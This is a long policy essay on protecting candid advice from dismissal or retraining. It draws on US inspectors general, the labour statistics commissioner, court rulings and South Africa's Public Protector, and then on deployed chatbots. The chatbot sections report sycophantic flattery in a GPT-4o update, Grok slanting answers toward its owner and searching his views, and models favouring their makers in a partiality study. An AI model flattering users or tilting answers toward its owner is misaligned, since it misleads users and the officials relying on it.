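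On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. According to an Associated Press story on TribLive, they included all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet agencies. Each received the same two-sentence email giving "changing priorities" as the reason, and the agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the president for the missing notice and reasons, but had received no reply eight months later.

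Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" the president had violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate them. According to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*, they had to show a harm that money could not repair. They could not, because the president could remove them again after 30 days by sending Congress a proper notice.

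Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. In July 2026, 18 months after the dismissals, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, still listed no relief, and Reyes was setting dates for the next round of filings.

Congress could also have responded by holding up the president's nominees or attaching conditions to his budget. Instead, by the time Reyes ruled, the Senate had confirmed a new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs, where one of the eight plaintiffs had worked. Lawfare (2025) had predicted that the independence of inspectors general would depend less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended them, and thought Congress was unlikely to do so.

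### A bad jobs report

The commissioner of labor statistics had even less legal protection. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of the Department of Labor but operates without its direction, partly to keep politics out of its work. Commissioners usually serve four years, but a president may dismiss them sooner.

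On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the figures were rigged to make him look bad but offered no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*, 2025). His economist Stephen Miran made a better argument, that such large revisions made the data less reliable and the bureau needed "fresh eyes" (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025). The revisions were large, but the bureau publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, so a revision isn't a sign of manipulation. An honest bureau has to publish unwelcome revisions too.

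The president announced this breach himself, so nobody had to detect it. But he had broken a custom, not a law, so McEntarfer had little to take to court. The Senate could still influence who replaced her. The White House withdrew its first nominee, E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, after economists of differing politics criticised the choice. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, thought his confirmation might ease worries about trust in the data. Sceptics may not be reassured, because Matsumoto was on leave at the White House when Trump chose him, but he was still one of the bureau's own economists.

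Dismissing the commissioner didn't alter any figure. The commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee, according to Value the Markets' *Trump removes official overseeing jobs data after dismal employment report*, and career staff run the surveys and do the calculations. Retraining an AI forecaster, by contrast, changes the numbers without removing the forecaster.

A dismissal can also frighten the people who remain. Every economist at the bureau now knows what happened to someone who published an unwelcome number. An AI adviser has an advantage over human staff because it can't be intimidated by another adviser's fate, although the engineers who maintain it can be.

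### The case for letting a president dismiss

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices endorsed a strong version of the view that elected leaders must be able to remove officials. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court held the statutory protection unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

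The majority argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame. In its view, the president needs officers to help him, but the power they use still belongs to him. If he can't dismiss them, they can use it against his wishes and he can blame them for the results, so voters can't tell who is responsible.

Much of this is persuasive when officials make binding decisions. A president elected on a promise to change competition policy can fairly complain if the previous president's appointees can block the change for years. Protected officials aren't necessarily neutral experts either. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have got his job mainly through party loyalty.

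The argument is weaker for officials who only advise. The majority quoted Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention who opposed giving the president a council. He said an able council would thwart the president, and with a weak one "he will shelter himself under their sanction". An AI adviser retrained to agree would be a very weak council. It wouldn't thwart the president, but he could cite its forecasts when his plan failed. Someone who shares the Court's concern about blame therefore has a reason to oppose the retraining, even while defending the president's right to dismiss people.

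The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect offices that have no executive power. It recalled an earlier decision that described powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possibly just an aid to lawmaking by Congress. A forecaster that reports to Congress might fit that description. Inspectors general are harder to classify, because they investigate and inform but work inside executive agencies.

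The Supreme Court also made an exception for the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it upheld the rule that a president may remove Federal Reserve governors only for cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls that ruling narrow, because the Court based it on the government's failure to let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case.

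The Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably fire at will most of the heads of dozens of other agencies with similar protections. The three dissenting justices objected that the decision upset more than a century of practice and predicted "chaos" over how far it reaches. Gorsuch worried that Congress had given these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them, and that those powers are now under a president's control. To take them back, Congress would probably need enough votes to overcome a veto.

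Lower-ranking career officials have done better so far. In July 2025 Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years, received an email dismissing her under Article II, the part of the Constitution that describes the president's powers. Furman (2026) explains in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that the law allows the government to dismiss such prosecutors only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", after giving them notice and a chance to reply. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman held that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*. In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*. Higher courts may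 yet reverse these rulings. If they stand, the likeliest witnesses to an order to retrain the budget adviser, such as an engineer who refuses it, could have better job protection than the head of a regulator.

*Slaughter* may also leave Congress free to regulate retraining. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must carry out their work. A law against training official models on an officeholder's approval looks more like such a rule than a limit on dismissing officers, since a model isn't an officer. A president could object that such a law interferes with his choice of advice.

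### A president who had to pay

South Africa's 1996 constitution created a Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government. She serves a single seven-year term and so has no reason to seek reappointment. The president can't dismiss her for an unwelcome report. The National Assembly can remove her only by a two-thirds vote, after a finding of misconduct, incapacity or incompetence.

In March 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported on the more than 200 million rand that the state had spent on President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla, supposedly for security. She found that some of the additions, including a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run, had nothing to do with security, and told him to repay a reasonable share of their cost. He did not pay, and his police minister produced a second report, which described the pool as a water supply for fighting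 fires and concluded that the president owed nothing. The National Assembly, where Zuma's party had a majority, accepted the minister's report.

Madonsela still had her job, but President Zuma had in effect replaced her advice with more agreeable advice. Two opposition parties took the matter to the Constitutional Court. On 31 March 2016 the judges ruled unanimously that her instructions were binding unless a court set them aside, and that both Zuma and the National Assembly had failed in their constitutional duties. The treasury calculated that Zuma owed about 7.8 million rand, and he paid it that September.

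Several things made this protection stronger than the American notice rule. The constitution gave Madonsela's instructions legal force, so the judges could enforce them, which was a more useful remedy than another month in office. The opposition parties had their own voters and reasons to sue, and could go to court when the majority in the National Assembly would not act. The president couldn't change the constitution or replace the judges by himself. The dispute was also much easier to judge than a disputed forecast would have been, because anyone could see that the swimming pool wasn't fire equipment.

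The removal of Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, partly addresses the worry that nobody can get rid of a bad watchdog. Courts set aside several of her reports, and in September 2023 the National Assembly voted 318 to 43 to remove her. An elected body can therefore keep the power to dismiss an adviser without giving that power to the person the adviser criticises.

### Putting the old adviser back

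In each of these cases, people outside the ruler's circle could see the breach. The Ming officials knelt in front of a palace, the inspectors general had emails to show a court, and Madonsela had published her report. If a minister quietly retrains a model, outsiders may see nothing, and then even a court as strong as South Africa's Constitutional Court would have no case. Such a court might need to hear from an engineer, or from an auditor who works for the legislature and can inspect the weights.

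A court that did hear the case would find an AI adviser easier to restore than a human one. Reyes worried that reinstating the inspectors general would cause disruption, because the president could immediately put them on leave and then remove them again. Humphrey died before the 1935 ruling in his favor, so his heirs collected his back pay. If a copy of the old weights had been saved, a court could order the ministry to use the earlier model again, and it would work exactly as before, though without the latest data.

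The order would achieve little if the law required only notice, because the minister could restore the candid model, wait 30 days and retrain it. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid using the minister's approval as a training signal, or make retraining depend on the consent of someone the minister can't dismiss. Even then, the order would work only if the minister obeyed the court, as Zuma eventually did.

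## Deployed AI models whose owners changed their answers

Companies have already changed what widely used AI models tell people, sometimes by retraining the models and sometimes by rewriting their instructions. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and xAI. Outsiders could see how the answers changed but mostly had to rely on the companies to explain why.

### Four days of flattery from ChatGPT

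The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 resembles the minister's order because it made users' approval part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this was one of several changes, along with fresher data and improvements to the model's memory. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

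The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their suspicion, and it released the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Employees told them that a new version, called HH internally, stood out in trials because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team that handled ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy, whereas OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag the problem. In both accounts, the company put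 trial users' approval ahead of its own experts' doubts.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about its flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

That version was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. A ministry that wanted to undo a bad retraining could face the same problem, because the longer it waited, the more improvements it would lose by returning to the old weights.

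OpenAI reversed the change without an order from a regulator, which is some evidence that owners can correct themselves. But it acted because many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users complained publicly about the flattery. A ministry's adviser has far fewer users, and the most powerful of them asked for the change. The retrained model would pass its trial because the minister liked it, as HH did because users liked it, and nobody outside the ministry would be there to complain.

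The commercial pressure continued. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Georgetown Law noted in July that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

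None of this suggests that OpenAI wanted so much flattery, or that it was trying to please its own leaders.

### Grok and Elon Musk's complaints

xAI made some changes to its chatbot, Grok, after complaints from Elon Musk, who runs the company. Grok answers questions in public on his social network, X.

The first known change in Musk's favor came in February 2025, when Grok briefly blocked search results saying that he and President Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Musk may not have been involved.

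Musk was openly involved in later changes to Grok's answers. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WBUR (2025).

To measure the wider shift in Grok's answers, New York Times reporters asked it 41 political questions using the system prompts (standing instructions) that xAI had given it over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the instructions from May, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok to be politically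 incorrect, and in the Times's test it associated the left with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk's control was therefore imprecise. It could also backfire, since Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after being told to be politically incorrect. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew that instruction.

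Most of the documented changes were to instructions. A business version of Grok that ran without them gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. However, the Times's method was designed to detect the effects of old prompts, so xAI may also have retrained the model. A candor protection that covered only retraining would have missed nearly everything the Times found.

The order of events suggests that Musk's displeasure prompted at least some of the changes. He could say he was correcting a biased model, since xAI says it aims for political neutrality and "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Owners should be able to correct bias, and a shift to the right isn't in itself an error, but xAI doesn't seem to have shown that the new answers were more accurate.

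### Looking up the owner's opinion

In July 2025 users noticed that a new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering contested questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch found the same behavior on other topics. The behavior was easy to discover because it appeared in the model's visible reasoning.

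xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own. Knowing that xAI had built it, it then looked for what the company or Musk had said. This is plausible. Willison had made a similar guess after getting Grok to print its instructions, which didn't mention Musk. In the experiments by So and Imas, too, some models favored the boss they reported to without any training to do so.

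xAI told the model to rely on independent analysis instead. It also wrote in the system prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports. That implies the habit came partly from the weights, but not that anyone had trained the model to have it.

In November 2025, xAI's Grok began telling users that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and the greatest person in modern history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions written to trick the model. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that many of the users' questions looked straightforward. Posts containing the praise disappeared, and xAI answered Engadget's questions only with "Legacy Media Lies".

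The praise began within days of the release of Grok 4.1, so the update is an obvious possible cause. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the new model was more sycophantic than Grok 4 on a test in which users suggest a wrong answer. The rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering, and to 23% when it didn't. But giving in to a user's mistake is different from praising the owner to someone who asked a neutral question. The link between the update and the praise is only an inference, which xAI could have tested by asking both versions the same questions.

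xAI's later safety reports don't fill this gap. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a sycophancy rate of 0.01%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 0.04%. Both use an internal test that again measures only whether the model gives in to users, so a model could score almost perfectly and still flatter Musk. The Grok 4.5 card also reports a 20.4% rate of "epistemic bias", which includes framing facts to favor one side of a contentious issue. The section on behavior in the Grok 4.6 card leaves that measure out.

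### Bad news about the company

Finke and Casper (2026) tested loyalty to the owner more directly in *Corporate Loyalty*. They used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favorable each answer was to the company in the story.

Some stories are worse than others, so the experiment compares each company's models with other companies' models. Suppose other companies' models score 0.40 on stories about company A and 0.50 on stories about its rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. If company A's own models score 0.55 and 0.50, they are 0.15 more favorable to company A than the other models' scores would lead one to expect. This is roughly what Finke and Casper call partiality, which can range from -1 to 1.

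| Company | Partiality toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | -0.003 |
| Google | -0.011 |

The last three figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one of the most biased replies, a user showed Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's opinions and asked how they should change their behavior toward xAI. The model answered that no changes were needed and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk".

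Finke and Casper can't say whether any company intended its models to be partial. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, but the models might also learn partiality from employees' writing or develop it on their own. At all four companies with partial models, the newest model was the least partial, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising tests.

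A slant this small would be nearly impossible to notice in a single conversation. A ministry that asked a model for advice on regulating the model's developer could get answers that slightly favor the developer every time without suspecting it.

### Rules that require agreement

A government can bring a model's answers into line with its views without owning the model. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The same article requires providers to make their models' output more accurate and reliable, so they may face conflicting duties on sensitive topics.

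A technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 makes the rules testable. Providers should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. They also need at least 500 questions that it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model should refuse no more than 5% of these, so a provider can't comply by making it avoid politics altogether.

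In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center is part of a rival government, which is a reason for caution. The comparison also can't separate deliberate training from the influence of Chinese text that already reflects official views. The rules alone don't seem to cause partiality toward a company, however, since DeepSeek's models showed it and Alibaba's did not.

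The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt tools that organisations develop only for their own use, so they are little evidence of what advice Chinese leaders get in private. They do show that a state can set detailed tests for a model's answers and make companies pass them. A candor protection would need similar tests and enforcement, which a government could use to impose orthodoxy instead. The United States also has an order on "truth-seeking" AI for federal agencies, though its aims are very different.

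### Retraining a model to answer

Retraining can also remove a slant. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that let anyone modify them. The following month the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. For example, when a user asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original recited China's official position instead of analysing the market.

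Perplexity says that human experts identified about 300 topics the Chinese government censors, and that it used these topics to build a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that the model answered them without censorship and that its reasoning was about as good as before.

Perplexity chose the topics, judged the answers and named the model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, so the answers it considered uncensored may reflect its own slant. The retraining also apparently hid some of the old behavior without removing it. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision but gave official-sounding refusals again in compressed form.

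A general ban on retraining would have prevented Perplexity's repair. The narrower rule against training on a leader's approval would have allowed it, because Perplexity didn't use its chief executive's ratings as the reward. Anyone who distrusts Perplexity can still compare its model with the original.

### How much governments rely on AI

In the executive summary of their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne write that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily, which overstates their evidence. In the body of the report, they write that 64% use AI "daily or several times per week", citing a survey by the consultancy EY (2024).

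That survey reached only 90 federal workers, all in senior grades, in June 2024. EY recruited them through a commercial panel, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The mistake about daily use may have started with EY, which describes the 64% as "near-daily" users in its text but as daily users in its chart.

By contrast, Digital IT News' *Eagle Hill Finds 61% of Government Employees Are not Using AI* reports that most government employees in another survey didn't use AI at work. Both results can be right if managers use AI much more than their staff do, or if the surveys took place at different times.

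Government use of AI has grown, but many projects are still pilots. In EY's 2026 survey of federal agency leaders, 50% reported several fully deployed AI projects and 38% were still running pilots, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Struggle to Scale AI Amid Legacy Tech, Skills Gaps, Survey Finds*.

None of these figures measures how often a minister or president acts on AI advice. The most common uses in EY's 2024 survey were summarising information, preliminary research and brainstorming, and 71% of federal users drafted documents with AI. A slanted model could therefore influence the briefings a leader receives, even if the leader never consults an AI directly.

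### Why a government case might stay hidden

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a government retraining its own adviser to please its leaders. There may be no such example yet, since governments still running pilots have had little opportunity to do this. But a lack of public reports would be weak evidence about whether it has happened.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one government has done this, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it if one had. Hearing nothing should lower the 30% only to about 28%. If the chance of the public hearing were 90% instead, hearing nothing should lower the 30% to about 4%.

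For a confidential adviser, the lower chance of discovery seems more realistic. Outsiders detected the changes in Grok's answers because it posts them in public, displayed its reasoning and ran on instructions that people could read. Finke and Casper needed access to 21 models to find a slant toward the companies that made them. Someone outside a finance ministry usually can't send its adviser a question. Even an outside auditor might miss the change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that most outside auditors can only query a model. In the hidden-objective experiment, the one team limited to queries failed to find the objective.

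Officials inside the ministry would have a better chance of noticing, but they might see only that the forecasts had become more optimistic. Unless an engineer told them about the minister's ratings, they could easily attribute the change to a routine update.

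## Legal limits on owners and advisers

Even if an engineer reported the minister's order, a court could act only if the order had broken a law. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general ban on training an AI adviser to please its principal. The closest rules now in force concern what the US government may buy. Most of the other relevant law is about subjects such as murals, auditors and grain warehouses. It gives some idea of when courts and legislatures have been willing to limit an owner, though it doesn't apply to a retrained model.

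### Murals and printer cartridges

Art is the best-known exception to an owner's freedom to alter their property. Under the US Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, a painter who has sold a painting can still stop its owner from intentionally distorting it in a way that would harm the painter's honor or reputation. The painter can waive this right in writing but can't transfer it.

The Act also contradicts the argument that anyone who may destroy a thing may alter it. It forbids destruction only of works "of recognized stature", but it also protects lesser works from distortion. The owner of an obscure portrait may therefore burn it, but may not repaint the face and exhibit the result as the artist's work.

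In 2013 the owner of 5Pointz, a group of warehouses in New York, whitewashed the graffiti that had made it famous, and in 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a $6.75 million award to the artists. But in 2023 the same court let Vermont Law School permanently cover two murals with panels despite the painter's objection, because hiding a work doesn't alter it. By analogy, the ministry could stop consulting its candid adviser but could not rewrite it.

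The analogy is limited. The Act covers only paintings, sculptures and a few similar works, in editions of 200 or fewer, and excludes anything employees make for their jobs. It also protects the artist rather than the public. A similar right over AI models would give the developer a veto, which it could use to block a good repair or waive for a higher price.

Courts have been much less sympathetic to sellers who try to control ordinary goods after a sale. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark, and it fitted those cartridges with chips to prevent refilling. Other companies bypassed the chips and sold refilled cartridges, and Lexmark sued one of them for infringing its patents. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a sale ends the seller's patent rights in the item, whatever restrictions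 the seller attaches. Lexmark could still sue customers who broke their agreements, but it couldn't use its patents against the refiller. The Court cited a centuries-old legal tradition against restrictions that follow goods from one owner to the next.

A court might take the same dislike to a developer selling a model on condition that buyers keep it candid. However, the decision concerns patents and sales, and developers usually license their models. A licence could forbid training the model on an official's approval, and a ministry that accepted the licence would breach it by ordering such training. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to discover the breach and be willing to sue its own customer.

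### Lawyers, auditors and bank models

The law on professional advice is more useful here because it deals with clients who dislike what they hear. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1, which most states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. Under the official comment, a lawyer may make advice as acceptable "as honesty permits" but may not withhold it because the client will find it unpalatable, which is very close to the distinction between warmth and sycophancy.

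But the duty falls on the lawyer, and the client remains free to dismiss her and hire someone more agreeable. The rule still does some good because the next lawyer has the same duty and can lose her licence for neglecting it. An AI model has no licence, and the rule affects AI only by making lawyers responsible for any advice they pass on from a model.

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities wanted papers in which an accounting firm had estimated how much more tax its client, an oil company, might have to pay. The firm argued that clients would be less open with their auditors if the government could read such papers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It reasoned that a lawyer is a client's confidential adviser, but an auditor who certifies public accounts takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client".

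A model whose forecasts go to parliament and lenders resembles the auditor. A model that the minister consults privately before a negotiation is more like the lawyer, and the case for making it independent of the minister is weaker.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress restricted the client as well. Executives and directors of a public company may not coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence its auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The Act also gives the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of management. It is the closest of these analogies to a rule against training an adviser on a minister's approval, because it restrains the person who wants good news. It might already apply to some retraining, for instance if an executive retrained a company's forecasting model to give the auditor false figures. But an enforcer has to show what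 the executive was trying to achieve, so a minister who sincerely thought the model was too pessimistic would probably escape a similar rule.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to the guidance, this depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. A team of engineers who report to the minister might be competent, but they would have poor incentives and little influence. The guidance was for banks, and the agencies wrote it with quantitative models such as credit scores in mind, long before people used chatbots for budget advice.

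### Grain, ice cream and reasons

*Munn v. Illinois* (1877) is the classic American case on firms that people can't avoid. Grain from the Midwest passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled the 14 grain warehouses and agreed on prices each year. Illinois set a maximum price. The warehouse owners objected that the state was taking their property, but the Supreme Court held that people who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control for as long as they continue that use. Justice Field warned in dissent that on this reasoning no property would be safe from a majority of the legislature.

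The Court abandoned the idea of a special class of public businesses in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), which upheld a minimum price for milk. Since then, US legislatures have generally needed only a rational basis for regulating a business. So a state could probably regulate how the water company with the retrained maintenance adviser makes decisions about its pipes, as long as the rule didn't restrict speech. But these cases only allow legislatures to regulate the company and don't themselves require anything of it.

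Company law already imposes a weak duty. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must make a good-faith effort to ensure that important information reaches the board. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from contaminated ice cream that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers at Blue Bell Creameries had received reports of listeria for years, but the board had no regular way to learn about food safety problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed. A water company's board could face a similar suit if it knowingly let the chief executive retrain an AI adviser to stop warning about burst pipes. Such suits are very hard to win, however, and any damages normally go to the company rather than to the households without water.

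Courts can also review government decisions without regulating the adviser behind them. A US agency that issues a regulation must examine the relevant data and explain its reasoning. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation for it seemed contrived. If an agency based a regulation on forecasts from a model it had trained to agree with the agency's head, a challenger who found out would have a good argument against the regulation. The same argument wouldn't work against the minister's budget, since US courts don't review a president's budget proposals in this way.

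### Candor behind closed doors

Another way to protect advisers is to keep their advice secret. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), President Nixon refused to give a prosecutor tapes of conversations with his aides. The Supreme Court agreed that presidents need some confidentiality, because people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". But it ordered him to hand over the tapes because his general interest in confidentiality didn't outweigh the need for specific evidence in a criminal trial.

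The Court's reason for secrecy applies poorly to an AI adviser. A model has no career to protect, so the prospect of publication won't make a given set of weights more cautious. But that prospect may affect the minister, who might avoid asking awkward questions if the answers could leak. The minister also has less reason to retrain an adviser that gives bad news in private. Some privacy could therefore help keep an AI adviser candid, but for a different reason from the one in *Nixon*.

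The trouble is that secrecy would protect a retrained adviser just as well, because it would also cover the ministry's records of the retraining.

Under US law on official documents, officials can often withhold their deliberations but not purely factual material that can be separated from them, as the Supreme Court explained in *EPA v. Mink* (1973). A legislature could adopt a similar compromise by keeping the minister's conversations with the adviser confidential but letting an auditor see what the engineers rewarded. It would be wise to write the auditor's access into law, because a ministry could otherwise argue that the ratings reveal its deliberations.

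### Truth as a condition of purchase

The closest thing to a candor rule for AI now in force is a US purchasing policy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars a model from manipulating its answers in favor of dogmas, and the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

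The first principle, like the standard proposed in *Truthful AI*, allows silence. It covers only responses to what users ask, so a model that never volunteered the shortfall might comply with it.

Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is the budget director's guidance on the order. It applies the policy to any language model an agency buys, however the agency deploys or "further modifie[s]" it. That seems to include a model that the agency buys and later retrains. But the memo works mainly through contract terms that bind the vendor, and the agency decides whether a model complies. If an agency builds its own model, it also decides whether the requirements apply, though it is expected to document how it trained and evaluated the model. National security systems are exempt. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements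 to models under free, open-source licences, but they should check such models before using them.

If the head of a US agency gave the minister's instruction, an economist there could complain about the new forecasts, because the memo requires agencies to let employees report answers that violate the principles. The agency itself would handle the complaint. If it dismissed the complaint, neither the economist nor a taxpayer could sue under the executive order, which states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

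Under the memo, agencies can request some information that would be very useful to an auditor, including details of any training that affects a model's factual accuracy, the standing instructions and any fine-tuning by a reseller. But the vendor supplies this information to the purchaser, and in a case like the minister's, the purchaser gave the order.

### Who owns the fine-tuned model?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the US government, has spent 2026 turning the policy into a standard clause. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. After strong criticism from industry, it published a second, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), in June. Two law firm articles explain what changed: *GSA Issues a Revised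 Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Custom work for the government, including fine-tuning | Government owns it, vendor keeps the base model | Same |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes stated in the contract |
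| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed |
| Vendor's duty on truthfulness | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure it | Ensure it |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose them | At any time, but it must explain an adverse finding |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer |

Under either draft, a government that paid a vendor to fine-tune an adviser would own the fine-tuned version. The March draft also required the vendor to treat that version as the government's confidential information and, unless told otherwise, to delete every copy when the contract ended. These terms are sensible ways to protect official secrets, but they would also stop the vendor from warning anyone about the retraining and could require it to delete the copy an auditor would need.

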